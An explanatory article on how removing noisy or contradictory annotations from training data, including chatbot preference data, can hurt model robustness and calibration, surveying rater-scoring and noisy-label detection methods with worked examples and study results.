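# When removing noisy or contradictory training data makes models less robust

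## What is removed when training data is cleaned

In machine learning, data cleaning means deleting or correcting training examples that a developer expects to teach a model the wrong thing. Much training data consists of judgements by human raters, or annotators, who label whether a photograph shows a truck, whether a comment is offensive, or which of two chatbot answers is better. The model learns to predict those labels. Raters make mistakes and disagree with one another, so developers often inspect the labels before training and discard some. The usual candidates for removal are labels that look wrong, raters who often disagree with the rest, items on which raters split, and comparisons that repeat or contradict one another.

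Cleaning can remove a large share of the data. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset that the chipmaker Nvidia built for training chatbots. The researchers and their labelling contractor discarded about half of all the annotations. Teams usually decide what to remove by checking how well raters agree. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), based on a review of 132 publications on label quality and interviews with ten researchers who had experience of labelling projects, found that teams rely on agreement as their main measure of quality even when they doubt it. But low agreement has several unrelated causes, and deleting data fixes only some of them.

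### Ten raters, two responses

Suppose ten people read a question and two chatbot responses to it, A and B. Seven prefer A and three prefer B. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one a rater preferred, so the developer now has ten preference pairs for the same comparison. What a model can learn from them depends on how the developer handles them.

| Practice | What remains | What is lost |
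|---|---|---|
| Keep every label | Ten records, seven for A and three for B | Nothing |
| Use a soft label | One item with a target of 0.7 for A | The number of raters and who they were |
| Take the majority label | One item: A preferred | The three dissents and the margin |
| Drop the item as contested | Nothing | The whole comparison |
| Drop the raters who dissent | Seven records, all for A | The three dissents, and those raters' labels on every other item |
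| Merge identical records | One record for A, one for B | The seven-to-three ratio |

A majority vote records a seven-to-three split and a ten-to-nothing one as the same label. Merging duplicate rows, or preference deduplication, also loses the ratio unless the program stores the counts. If the program treats rows with the same prompt, responses and winner as duplicates, it leaves one row for each side, which turns a clear preference for A into a tie. If it ignores the winner when it looks for duplicates, only one row remains, and which one may depend on the order of the file.

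Real pipelines combine these steps. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a later and larger Nvidia dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five ratings per comparison on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three ratings closest to each other, dropped the comparison if those three still differed by more than two points, and rounded the average. If five raters gave −2, −2, −1, 2 and 2, this rule would keep the first three and record −2, meaning that the first response is better. The recorded label would not show that two of the five raters preferred the second response.

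### Why raters give conflicting labels

Any of the three votes for B might be a random slip, such as a click on the wrong button. In a systematic error, the rater has misread the instructions and applies the wrong rule every time, for example by always rewarding the longer answer. More raters will outvote a slip but not a misreading they share, and Harvey and colleagues warn that raters can agree while all misinterpreting the task in the same way. Slips and misreadings are both annotation errors, meaning labels that the rater would withdraw on reflection. A careless answer involves no judgement, because it comes from a spam annotator, who clicks through the task for the money without paying attention to it.

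Sometimes the problem is the item itself. One prompt in HelpSteer2 told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as such a server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are fair readings of the request. Harvey and colleagues separate cases where the instructions leave the answer open from cases where the item itself contains too little information. Better instructions help only in the first case. In the second, dropping the item may well be sensible.

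Raters can also understand everything and still differ in their values or tastes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response lists some, and the other says there are none. *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gives the name human label variation to differences like this, where each label is defensible.

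Plain error seems to explain only a minority of the disagreements between raters in chatbot preference data. Zhang and colleagues found that raters diverged on 39 percent of the pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and on 24 percent of those in the unfiltered version of another, HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often several to one pair. Raters' preferences about length played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref disagreements and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 ones. Mistakes in the responses, which some raters missed or weighed differently, played a part in 14 and 24 percent respectively. Assigning causes took judgement, and the researchers agreed only moderately on them. The figures also don't carry over to tasks such as identifying animals in photographs, where most items have a right answer.

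Finally, a single rater's scores can conflict with each other, because the rater may have no stable preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found one rater who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a routine greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Psychologists call such answers non-attitudes, meaning that people give them only because someone asked. On harder questions, people may form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and form a different one the next time.

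Estimates of how much raters contradict themselves vary a good deal, probably because consistency depends on the question. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al., 2025), raters who repeated four language tasks after two weeks matched their own earlier labels on 74.2 percent of items and matched each other on 66.7 percent, so much of what looks like disagreement between people may be inconsistency within them. However, the study had only 16 raters and used items that had already caused high disagreement. Raters were more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how alike language models' outputs are. When they saw the same pair of responses again in reversed order, their scores moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale.

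In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm, out of 100, than the less consistent half did. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters therefore reduced the scatter but also reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether a model trained on the filtered ratings would be any better.

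### Random noise and noise that depends on the item

Much of the theory about tolerating wrong labels, or label noise, uses a simple model of how they arise. In this model, T<sub>ij</sub>(x) is the probability that an item x whose true class is i receives the label j. In the simplest version, this probability does not depend on x, and every wrong class is equally likely. With ten classes and an 18 percent error rate, each wrong class gets 2 percent. The true class is still by far the most common label for any kind of item, so a learner with enough data can find it. A slightly richer version lets the error depend on the class, so that raters mistake trucks for cars more often than for frogs. If the error also depends on the item, wrong labels are concentrated on particular items, such as blurred trucks photographed from behind. For those items, the wrong label may be the most common one, and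 training on more data of the same kind will then reinforce the error.

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people's labeling errors depend on the image. Paid online workers relabeled the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, with three workers per image. A single worker was wrong about 18 percent of the time, and a majority vote reduced this to 9.03 percent. Independent, evenly scattered errors would have left only about 6 percent wrong after the vote, so the errors cluster. A statistical test confirmed that they depend on the image, because groups of similar-looking images within a single class had different patterns of error.

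Wei and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the human labels and on artificial labels with the same error rates in each class. Accuracy was 4 to 9 points lower with the human labels, which matters for any claim that neural networks tolerate label noise. Yet some of the human "errors" correctly described the image. In CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes, several pictures show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", so workers who wrote "man" were counted as wrong.

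### How preference data trains a chatbot

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers train it on preference pairs and then adjust the chatbot until its responses score highly, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

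Here r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are the two scores, and the probability that a rater chooses A depends only on the difference between them. Equal scores give 50 percent, and scoring A about 0.85 higher than B gives the 70 percent in the ten-rater example. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each response has one score regardless of who is judging, so under this formula the three raters who chose B differ from the other seven only by chance.

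Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It starts from a frozen copy of the language model and raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, measured against that copy. The quantity β log [π(y|x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x)] replaces the score r. Here π is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, π<sub>ref</sub> is the frozen copy's probability, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the copy. Standard DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula, so it still assumes a single score for everyone.

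Both methods are instances of value learning, the wider effort to infer what people want from their choices, ratings or behaviour.

### What counts as robust

Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up when conditions get harder, and researchers use the word in at least four ways. The first is accuracy on changed inputs, such as reworded questions or photographs from another camera. The second is accuracy for the group the model serves worst, which can be low even when average accuracy is high. The third is resistance to people who craft inputs to fool the model or plant bad examples in its training data. The fourth is calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and observed frequencies, which matters most on contested items. In the ten-rater comparison, a well-calibrated model would put the chance that a rater prefers A near 70 percent. A model that put it at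 99 percent would be poorly calibrated but just as accurate, because it would pick the same winner.

A single cleaning step can improve some of these measures and worsen others. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network trained on single workers' labels reached 85.0 to 86.5 percent accuracy, and majority voting raised this to 87.8 percent. But *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained on aggregated labels are often miscalibrated about how far people's opinions differ. Similarly, deleting raters who disagree with the rest might remove both an attacker's planted labels and the only labels from members of a small community, because both stand out from the majority. Resistance to attack would then improve while accuracy for that community fell.

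### Two views of the same labels

On one view, noise misleads the learner, so a smaller clean dataset is better than a larger noisy one. The CIFAR-10 experiment is good evidence for this because only the labels changed. Accuracy was 92.9 percent with the official labels and 77.7 percent with the worst of each image's three human labels. Wang and colleagues also argue that noisy ratings can confuse a model about what earns a high score. Their reward model, trained on HelpSteer2, reached 88.8 percent on RewardBench, which tests whether such models pick the better response. The same base model reached 73.9 percent after training on HH-RLHF, a preference dataset roughly ten times the size. This comparison is weaker evidence for filtering, since HelpSteer2 also had newer responses and different raters.

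The opposing view is that apparent noise carries information about the cases a model will meet in deployment. Plank cites a 2015 study by Jamison and Gurevych in which training only on high-agreement items could lower performance, and a 2020 study by Swayamdipta and colleagues in which training on ambiguous examples improved a model's performance on data unlike its training set. Fleisig and colleagues add that a rater whose labels are far from the average may know more than the others, for instance because they belong to the community that a comment insults. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) goes further, arguing on grounds of fairness that developers should preserve differences between raters for their own sake, whatever the effect on performance.

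The two views are compatible because they can describe different rows in the same dataset. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) distinguishes random variation, which a model cannot usefully learn, from systematic variation, which it can. Applying that distinction to a real dataset is harder, because a misclick, a bored rater's careless choice and a considered dissent all produce the same "B preferred" entry.

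## Telling mistakes and careless answers from real disagreement

To find out why a rater chose B, a developer has to look beyond that entry to the rater's other labels, other people's answers for the same item, the rater's answer to the same question on another day, or the rater's reasons. Most methods use only the labels, because most datasets contain nothing else.

Plank chose the term "human label variation" partly because "disagreement" suggests that only one side can be right. In one of Plank's examples, someone asks whether everything is OK and gets the reply, "I'm just mad at my agent." A rater who has to label that reply yes or no can defend either choice. Plank also called for more work on telling such defensible answers from errors.

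Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a tool that survey researchers use for unreliable answers. They write a label as a sum:

Y<sub>ijt</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> + ρ<sub>i</sub> + σ<sub>ijt</sub>

Y is the label that rater i gives item j on occasion t, and μ is the item's true label. The other terms are errors that come from the item's difficulty (β), the rater's lasting tendencies (ρ), and passing causes such as tiredness (σ). Suppose two people judge some factual claims twice. They have a lasting difference on the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, because one says "true" both times and the other, who knows less medicine, says "false" both times. On the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, one of them says "true" the first time but slips and says "false" the second.

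If each person had judged each claim only once, the slip and the lasting difference could have looked identical. Few labelling projects ask the same person twice about an item, so most methods have to rely on patterns across many items. The equation also assumes that each item has one true label. For tasks such as detecting hate speech, Chew and colleagues offer a second version in which the true label can differ between raters, and a test of which version fits a dataset better.

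### How methods score raters

The oldest method in common use dates from 1979, when Dawid and Skene proposed estimating the true labels and each rater's error rates together. Every rater i gets a table e<sub>i</sub>(k, l), the probability of answering l when the truth is k. The calculation starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and fills in each table by comparing the rater's answers with that guess. It then re-estimates the truth for each item:

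P(truth is k) ∝ p(k) × e<sub>1</sub>(k, l<sub>1</sub>) × e<sub>2</sub>(k, l<sub>2</sub>) × …

Here p(k) is how common label k is overall, and l<sub>1</sub>, l<sub>2</sub> and so on are the labels the item received. The two steps repeat until the estimates converge. A rater who calls too many comments offensive can still be useful, because the table records that habit and the formula corrects for it.

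MACE, which Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, has an explicit account of spam. On each item, rater j either gives the true label, with probability θ<sub>j</sub>, or ignores the item and answers from habit:

P(rater j answers a) = θ<sub>j</sub> × [a is the true label] + (1 − θ<sub>j</sub>) × ζ<sub>j</sub>(a)

The bracket equals 1 if the answer is the true label and 0 otherwise. θ<sub>j</sub> is the rater's competence, and ζ<sub>j</sub> describes the rater's habit, such as clicking "no" every time or clicking at random. Developers usually use MACE to weight labels, but some remove every rater whose competence falls below a threshold.

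CrowdTruth scores raters without estimating a true label. It multiplies two measures of a rater's agreement, one with each of the other raters individually and one with their combined answers. Items on which people split count for less, so disagreeing about an ambiguous item lowers a rater's score only slightly. Agreement with a high-scoring rater counts for more, which makes the scores depend on each other, so the program recalculates them all until they stop changing.

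Cohen's kappa is simpler. It compares how often two raters agree, p<sub>o</sub>, with how often they would agree by chance given how frequently each uses each label, p<sub>e</sub>:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. To score a rater, a developer averages that rater's kappas with each of the other raters.

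### A dissenter who scores like a spammer

Suppose a group of raters decides whether ten comments are offensive, and all but three give identical answers. One of the three belongs to a community that several comments mention. This rater recognises coded insults that the others miss and sees nothing wrong with a slur that members use affectionately among themselves. Another clicks at random, and the third always clicks "not offensive". The table shows how many comments each calls offensive.

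| Comments | Most raters | Dissenter | Random clicker | Fixed clicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2: open abuse | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3–4: slur used affectionately | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5–7: coded insults | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 8–10: harmless | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agreement with most raters | – | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Kappa with most raters | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most raters call four of the ten comments offensive. The dissenter flags two of those four and three of the other six, and so agrees with the majority on half of the comments. Chance alone would produce the same rate of agreement (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5), so kappa is 0. Because the dissenter flags half of each group, the dissenter's label carries no information about the truth if the majority's answers are treated as the truth. Dawid–Skene therefore gives that label no weight, and the best-fitting MACE competence is zero, as it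 is for both clickers. CrowdTruth doesn't correct for chance, so it would score the fixed clicker slightly higher than the dissenter.

These scores are accurate in one respect, because the dissenter's labels don't help predict what the majority thinks. But those labels would help a great deal in predicting how the dissenter's community reads the comments. A second rater from that community might match the dissenter on all ten, but the pool has only one such rater, so the labels can't show this.

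### What happened when researchers removed suspected spammers

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested MACE, CrowdTruth and average kappa on real data with known spammers. Such data is scarce because projects often lose or withhold the answers of people they exclude, and the researchers could use only two of the 22 datasets they considered. In DICES-350, 123 raters judged the same 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale, and quality checks had marked 19 of them as spammers. The other dataset was a survey in which 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, used a seven-point scale to answer 16 questions about their experience of the work. Checks had marked 40 of these workers as spammers.

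The researchers ranked everyone by each score, removed the lowest-ranked people in growing numbers, and compared the remaining labels with those of the genuine raters. The scores were poor at finding spammers. Because most people in both datasets are genuine, a filter that removes nobody correctly classifies about 85 percent of the DICES raters and 81 percent of the survey workers. No method beat that baseline on the survey. On DICES, MACE and kappa beat it while they removed fewer than 10 percent of raters, and did best at 2 to 4 percent. CrowdTruth quickly fell below it.

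Filtering also changed the distribution of answers. On the survey, the average answer stayed close to that of the genuine workers until about 5 percent of people had been removed, then moved away from it under every method. CrowdTruth moved the average on DICES much faster than the other methods did, and it reduced the variety of answers most sharply in both datasets. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing fewer than 5 percent of raters. But 5 percent is about six people in DICES and ten in the survey, so even a perfect ranking would leave at least 13 of the 19 spammers in DICES and 30 of the 40 in the survey.

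The methods struggle partly because they rely on assumptions that don't fit how real spammers behave. When the researchers measured how varied each person's answers were, most spammers fell within the normal range. The few outside it varied less than genuine raters, giving nearly the same answer every time. To check this, the researchers added artificial spammers. All three methods caught the ones who answered at random. When the artificial spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa failed to catch them on both datasets, because many other people give that answer too on a subjective task. MACE caught all of them on DICES but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer. MACE treated that answer as correct and rated the people who always gave it as highly competent.

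The study covered only two datasets, and its spammer labels came from quality checks that may sometimes be wrong. It also measured labels, not the performance of models trained on them, so we don't know how much the distortion would harm a model. Scoring raters is easier to justify when questions have right answers. Hovy and colleagues found that MACE's competence score tracked a rater's share of correct answers more closely than agreement measures did. For subjective tasks, Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding evidence from outside the labels, such as the time a rater spent or answers to a few test questions that nobody could reasonably dispute. In the ten-comment example, one such question would probably distinguish the rater who always clicks the same answer from the one who sincerely disagrees.

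### Asking raters for their reasons

Another approach is to ask people why they chose a label and whether they still stand by it. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, did this for natural language inference, a task in which a rater reads a premise and decides whether a second statement is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Four trained annotators labeled 500 items on which earlier raters had disagreed. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation made sense, including their own, without being shown who had written it. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own explanation.

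In one example, the premise is that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and annotators judged the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, but in the second round all four annotators, including that one, rejected the explanation for it. Another chose contradiction because the premise gives the price in cents, not dollars. That annotator also rejected their own explanation later, but two colleagues accepted it. The rule counts both labels as errors, although a vote among colleagues would have kept the contradiction label.

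The second round turned up many mistakes, with annotators taking back at least one of their own labels on 37.6 percent of items. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average item still had 1.5 valid labels, down from 1.76, so most of the variation remained. The method is slow, since each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. The tests covered only English and only this task.

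Weber-Genzel and colleagues then checked whether cheaper methods could find the same errors. They used each method to rank 878 labels from most to least suspicious and counted the errors in the top 100. Random order would give about 15. A standard method, which flags labels that are hard for a model to learn during training, found 24. GPT-4, given the explanations, found 46, and counting approvals from the other annotators found 47. Even with the best of these rankings, deleting the top 100 labels would have removed more valid labels than errors.

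In a follow-up study, removing even the labels that raters had themselves withdrawn as errors made models worse at predicting a crowd's answers. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the VariErr labels with and without the withdrawn ones, then tested them on 550 other items, each with labels from 100 crowd workers. Removing the withdrawn labels raised the KL divergence between the models' predictions and the spread of the crowd's answers (zero means identical distributions) from 0.170 to 0.251 for BERT and from 0.167 to 0.247 for RoBERTa. The models' F1 on the crowd's labels, a score that combines precision and recall, also fell slightly.

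This may be partly due to how the researchers built the training targets. They gave every remaining label an equal share, so deleting one of two labels turned an even split into certainty. Models are also scored on how well they predict what 100 people will say, including their mistakes. A fair number of crowd workers may give an answer that one expert withdraws on reflection.

Zuo and colleagues also had language models write explanations for the possible labels and judge whether those explanations were sound. Deleting the human labels that the models judged unsupported raised F1 above the unfiltered baseline in all 24 combinations of judging model, prompt and trained model. But in 23 of the 24, the trained model's predictions matched the crowd's label distribution less closely. The deletions therefore help if the goal is to predict a single label but hurt if the goal is a calibrated model.

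### Using the rater's background

Few existing datasets include raters' explanations, but some record each rater's age, gender or education. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses this information to modify MACE, estimating a true label for each group of raters on each item instead of a single true label per item. It assumes that a competent rater gives their own group's label and, as in MACE, that a rater who isn't paying attention answers from habit. If several members of a group disagree with the majority on the same items, the method can treat this as the group's view instead of as incompetence.

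The researchers tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 raters in two groups, one four times the size of the other. They varied how often the groups held different views and how often raters answered carelessly. NUTMEG's competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with the raters' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE's. NUTMEG also recovered most of the smaller group's labels, while MACE, Dawid–Skene and majority voting got more of them wrong the more the groups differed. But the simulation followed NUTMEG's assumptions, with members of each group agreeing perfectly whenever they paid attention, so the comparison favours it.

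A small group's view is hard to identify from only a few labels per item. In a further simulation with five labels per item, NUTMEG identified the smaller group's view 92 percent of the time when that group made up 30 percent of raters, but only 72 percent of the time when it made up 10 percent. Guessing between the two possible labels would be right 50 percent of the time. If raters are assigned at random, about 59 percent of items with five labels will have none from a group that makes up a tenth of the pool. Even with 15 labels per item, accuracy for such a group was only 89 percent. Ivey and colleagues advise making sure that each group labels enough items, which costs less than buying more labels from everybody.

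On real data the results were mixed. The researchers trained models to predict how different groups would rate the politeness and offensiveness of texts. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels matched new raters' answers better than models trained on majority labels, MACE's labels or every individual label. This held for groups divided by age, education and gender, but not by race. For offensiveness, the approaches did not differ significantly. When the researchers read the examples, they found that many disagreements reflected personal taste, which age or gender doesn't predict well. For example, raters disagreed about whether a compliment that contains a swear word is offensive. NUTMEG still treats a person who disagrees with their own group as careless, so it preserves only disagreement between the recorded groups.

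### Deleting only contradictions

The most cautious rule is to delete data only when it contradicts itself. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies this rule in training a reward model on about 130,000 preference samples. Each response in a pair also carries a quality label of good, normal or bad. If the preferred response has the lower label, the researchers treat the pair as an error and drop it. If one person rates the two responses good and normal while another rates them good and bad, the researchers keep both records, because both people prefer the same response and disagree only about how much better it is.

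Fewer than 0.1 percent of the samples broke the rule, so it deletes almost nothing and can explain little of the reward model's accuracy. It also misses most of the conflicts that matter in preference data. In the example of ten raters who split seven to three, the rule would delete nothing if each rater's quality labels matched their own choice. It would also keep answers from a spammer who clicked consistently.

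For general chatbot data, the researchers produced the quality labels by averaging GPT-4o's scores and sorting them into the three levels. They corrected the labels by hand for questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. On other questions, a "contradiction" may just mean that GPT-4o and whoever recorded the preference judged the responses differently. The rule is better justified when the same person provides both the preference and the quality labels.

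### When AI suggestions shape the labels

All of these methods start from the labels that raters submit. But raters increasingly begin with a model's suggested label, which may reduce disagreement before anyone applies a filter. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) tested this in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* They had 18 people mark events in surveillance-style videos and class them as normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five with a model's suggested segments and labels already on the screen, which they could accept, change or remove.

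With suggestions, people worked 23 percent faster and agreed with each other more, with the agreement score rising from 0.62 to 0.67. They converged mostly on timing. The spread in where they placed the end of an event fell from 2.10 to 1.21, while the variety of event labels hardly changed, from 1.18 to 1.17. Variety in the normal-or-abnormal judgement fell slightly more, from 0.64 to 0.60. People changed most of the suggested segments, leaving only 24 percent untouched and relabelling half, but they never deleted one.

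In this study, suggestions mostly cleaned up boundaries without changing people's opinions about the events. The researchers call it a pilot and warn that it was too small to detect subtle changes, such as the loss of a minority reading. The participants were university volunteers, and the study used only one model and one interface. A more persuasive model, or a task in which people only approve a suggested answer, could have a larger effect.

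Any such effect would also distort the scores of raters who are judged by how often they agree. Raters who follow the same suggestion agree because of it, so they would score higher than a colleague who ignored it and judged the video independently. Gutiérrez and colleagues recommend keeping each person's labels along with a record of what the model suggested and what the person changed. A developer could then check for this effect before removing any raters.

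## Removing examples suspected of wrong labels

Many training sets have only one label per item, with no explanation and no record of who gave it. Developers who want to clean such a set usually train a model on it and look for items where the model's prediction conflicts with the recorded label. They delete those items and train a new model on the rest. This works if most labels are right, because the model then learns the general pattern and wrong labels conflict with it. Methods differ mainly in how they measure the conflict and how much of it they allow before deleting an item.

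### Confident learning, step by step

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced confident learning in 2021. Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs, 600 labeled "car" and 400 labeled "truck". The developer splits them into five parts and trains five models, leaving out a different part each time. Each model then estimates the probability that each photograph in the part left out shows a truck, so every photograph gets an estimate from a model that wasn't trained on its label.

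The developer next sets a threshold for each class. Suppose the average truck probability is 0.80 for photographs labelled "truck" and 0.15 for those labelled "car". A photograph then counts as a confident truck if its truck probability is 0.80 or above, and as a confident car if it is 0.15 or below. Averages work better than a fixed cut-off such as 0.5 because a model may be less sure about one class than the other. The developer can then fill in a table of counts.

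| Recorded label | Confident car | Confident truck | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car (600) | 420 | 30 | 150 |
| Truck (400) | 20 | 260 | 120 |

The suspected errors are the 30 "cars" that look like trucks and the 20 "trucks" that look like cars. The simplest rule, which Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023) describe in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, deletes all 50. The full method can also estimate how many labels are wrong overall. Of the 450 photographs labelled "car" that passed either threshold, 30 (6.7 percent) looked like trucks. This rate suggests about 40 errors among all 600, and the developer can delete the 40 photographs that conflict most strongly with their labels.

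The theory behind confident learning assumes that the chance of a labeling error depends only on the true class. The human labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 don't fit that assumption, because their errors clustered on particular images. The method can still be used on such data, but its theoretical guarantees don't apply.

### Losses and margins during training

Small-loss selection uses a network's loss on each example during training to identify labels that are probably wrong. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the recorded label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. Networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise the exceptions, so wrong labels mostly have high losses early in training. A developer can keep a fixed share of the examples with the lowest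 losses, or fit two overlapping curves to the distribution of losses and treat the examples that belong to the higher-loss curve as mislabelled. In co-teaching, a 2018 method, two networks train side by side and each picks the low-loss examples that the other learns from.

The area-under-the-margin score, which Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, also follows each example through training. A network gives every class a raw score, z, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The margin is the score of the recorded label minus the highest score of any other class, and the researchers average it over T passes through the data:

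AUM = (1/T) × Σ<sub>t</sub> [z<sub>label</sub>(t) − highest other z(t)]

Suppose a photograph of a bird carries the label "dog". Other bird photographs push up its "bird" score, while its own label pushes up its "dog" score. If its margins in the first three passes are −4, −3 and −1, its AUM so far is about −2.7. Averaging matters because the margin fluctuates from pass to pass. In one comparison from CIFAR-10, the margins of a correct and a mislabelled image crossed several times during training, but their running averages stayed apart after the first few passes.

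It is harder to decide how low a score must be to justify deleting an example. Zero would be a bad cut-off, because on a version of CIFAR-100 with 40 percent artificial errors, up to 40 percent of the correctly labelled images scored below zero. Pleiss and colleagues add an extra class and move some randomly chosen training examples into it. These threshold samples are certainly mislabelled, so the network can fit them only by memorising them. The developer deletes any example outside this group that scores no higher than the group's 99th percentile, then repeats the process with a different group to check the examples used as threshold samples the first time. Both runs stop about halfway through normal training, before the network has memorised everything.

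Pleiss and colleagues found that deleting suspected examples worked well against random errors. With 40 percent of CIFAR-10's labels replaced at random, it cut the test error from 43.3 to 12.5 percent. Deleting all the mislabelled images and no others would have given 9.7 percent. The gains were smaller on data with natural errors. On about 100,000 images labelled by the web searches that found them, deleting 17.8 percent reduced the error from 21.4 to 19.8 percent. On the original CIFAR-100, deleting 13 percent reduced it from 33.0 to 31.8 percent, whereas deleting images at random increased it. On ImageNet, which has more careful labels, deleting 2.7 percent left the error about the same, at 24.4 percent compared with 24.2 percent without deletion.

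The choice of detector mattered a lot. A rival method that filters by cross-validation deleted 27.4 percent of CIFAR-100 and raised the error to 38.2 percent. The AUM method also did poorly when the mistakes were consistent. When 40 percent of the images in each CIFAR-10 class were given the label of the next class, deletion reduced the error only from 43.7 to 41.3 percent, while perfect removal reduced it to 10.8 percent. If 40 percent of birds are labeled "dog", the network can learn "this kind of bird is a dog" as a pattern.

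### Why rare examples look like errors

Suppose the 400 truck photographs include one correctly labelled three-wheeled delivery truck that resembles a small car. The table compares it with an ordinary truck and with a car mislabelled as a truck. The numbers are invented but typical.

| Photograph labelled "truck" | Truck probability when held out | Loss early in training | Area under the margin |
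|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | 0.95 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Three-wheeled truck | 0.10 | 2.1 | −1.2 |
| Mislabelled car | 0.05 | 2.8 | −2.0 |

Suppose a training set contains only one photograph of a three-wheeled truck, correctly labelled "truck". Confident learning holds out the photograph and classifies it with a model that has never seen a three-wheeled truck. The model confidently predicts "car", so the method deletes the photograph. Small-loss selection also discards it, because its loss is high while common patterns favour "car" and the network hasn't yet memorised the exception. The margin between its "truck" score and the highest other score is negative for the same reason.

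Pleiss and colleagues designed their score to separate difficult examples from wrong ones, and to some extent it does. In their illustration, correctly labelled dog images that were hard to learn still had positive scores, because training on other dog images moved the network towards the right answer. When an example is one of a kind, no similar examples have this effect, and the network has to memorise its label, as it does for the threshold samples. The cut-off may well flag such an example as mislabelled.

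Memorising such examples can be worthwhile. Vitaly Feldman made this argument in a 2020 paper, *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, and Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, builds on it. Suppose there are 5,000 unusual kinds of vehicle, and each makes up one in 50,000 of the vehicles on the road. A training set of 50,000 photographs will contain about one of each. But together the 5,000 kinds account for a tenth of the vehicles that the model will meet, so deleting their photographs could cost several points of accuracy. In Feldman's bound, mistakes on each kind add to the lowest error that any method could achieve:

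error ≥ lowest achievable error + Σ<sub>l</sub> τ<sub>l</sub> × (number of kinds seen l times that the model gets wrong)

The weight τ<sub>l</sub> is the expected frequency, in new data, of a kind of example that appeared l times in training. For kinds that appeared once, it is on the order of 1/n in a training set of n examples, provided that rare kinds make up a sizeable share of the data. The argument is weaker when the model can predict the right answer for a rare kind from similar examples, because then memorisation is unnecessary.

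Liu asks what happens when the labels of these rare kinds may also be wrong. With two classes and a 20 percent chance that each label is wrong, a kind that appears 11 times will have mostly wrong labels only about 1 percent of the time. This rises to 10 percent for a kind that appears three times and 20 percent for one that appears once. Liu studied two methods that keep all the data but adjust the training loss to allow for wrong labels. Both tend to push the model towards the label that most examples of a kind carry. This helps with common kinds, but when most of a rare kind's labels are wrong, it makes the model worse than if it had memorised the mix of labels it was given.

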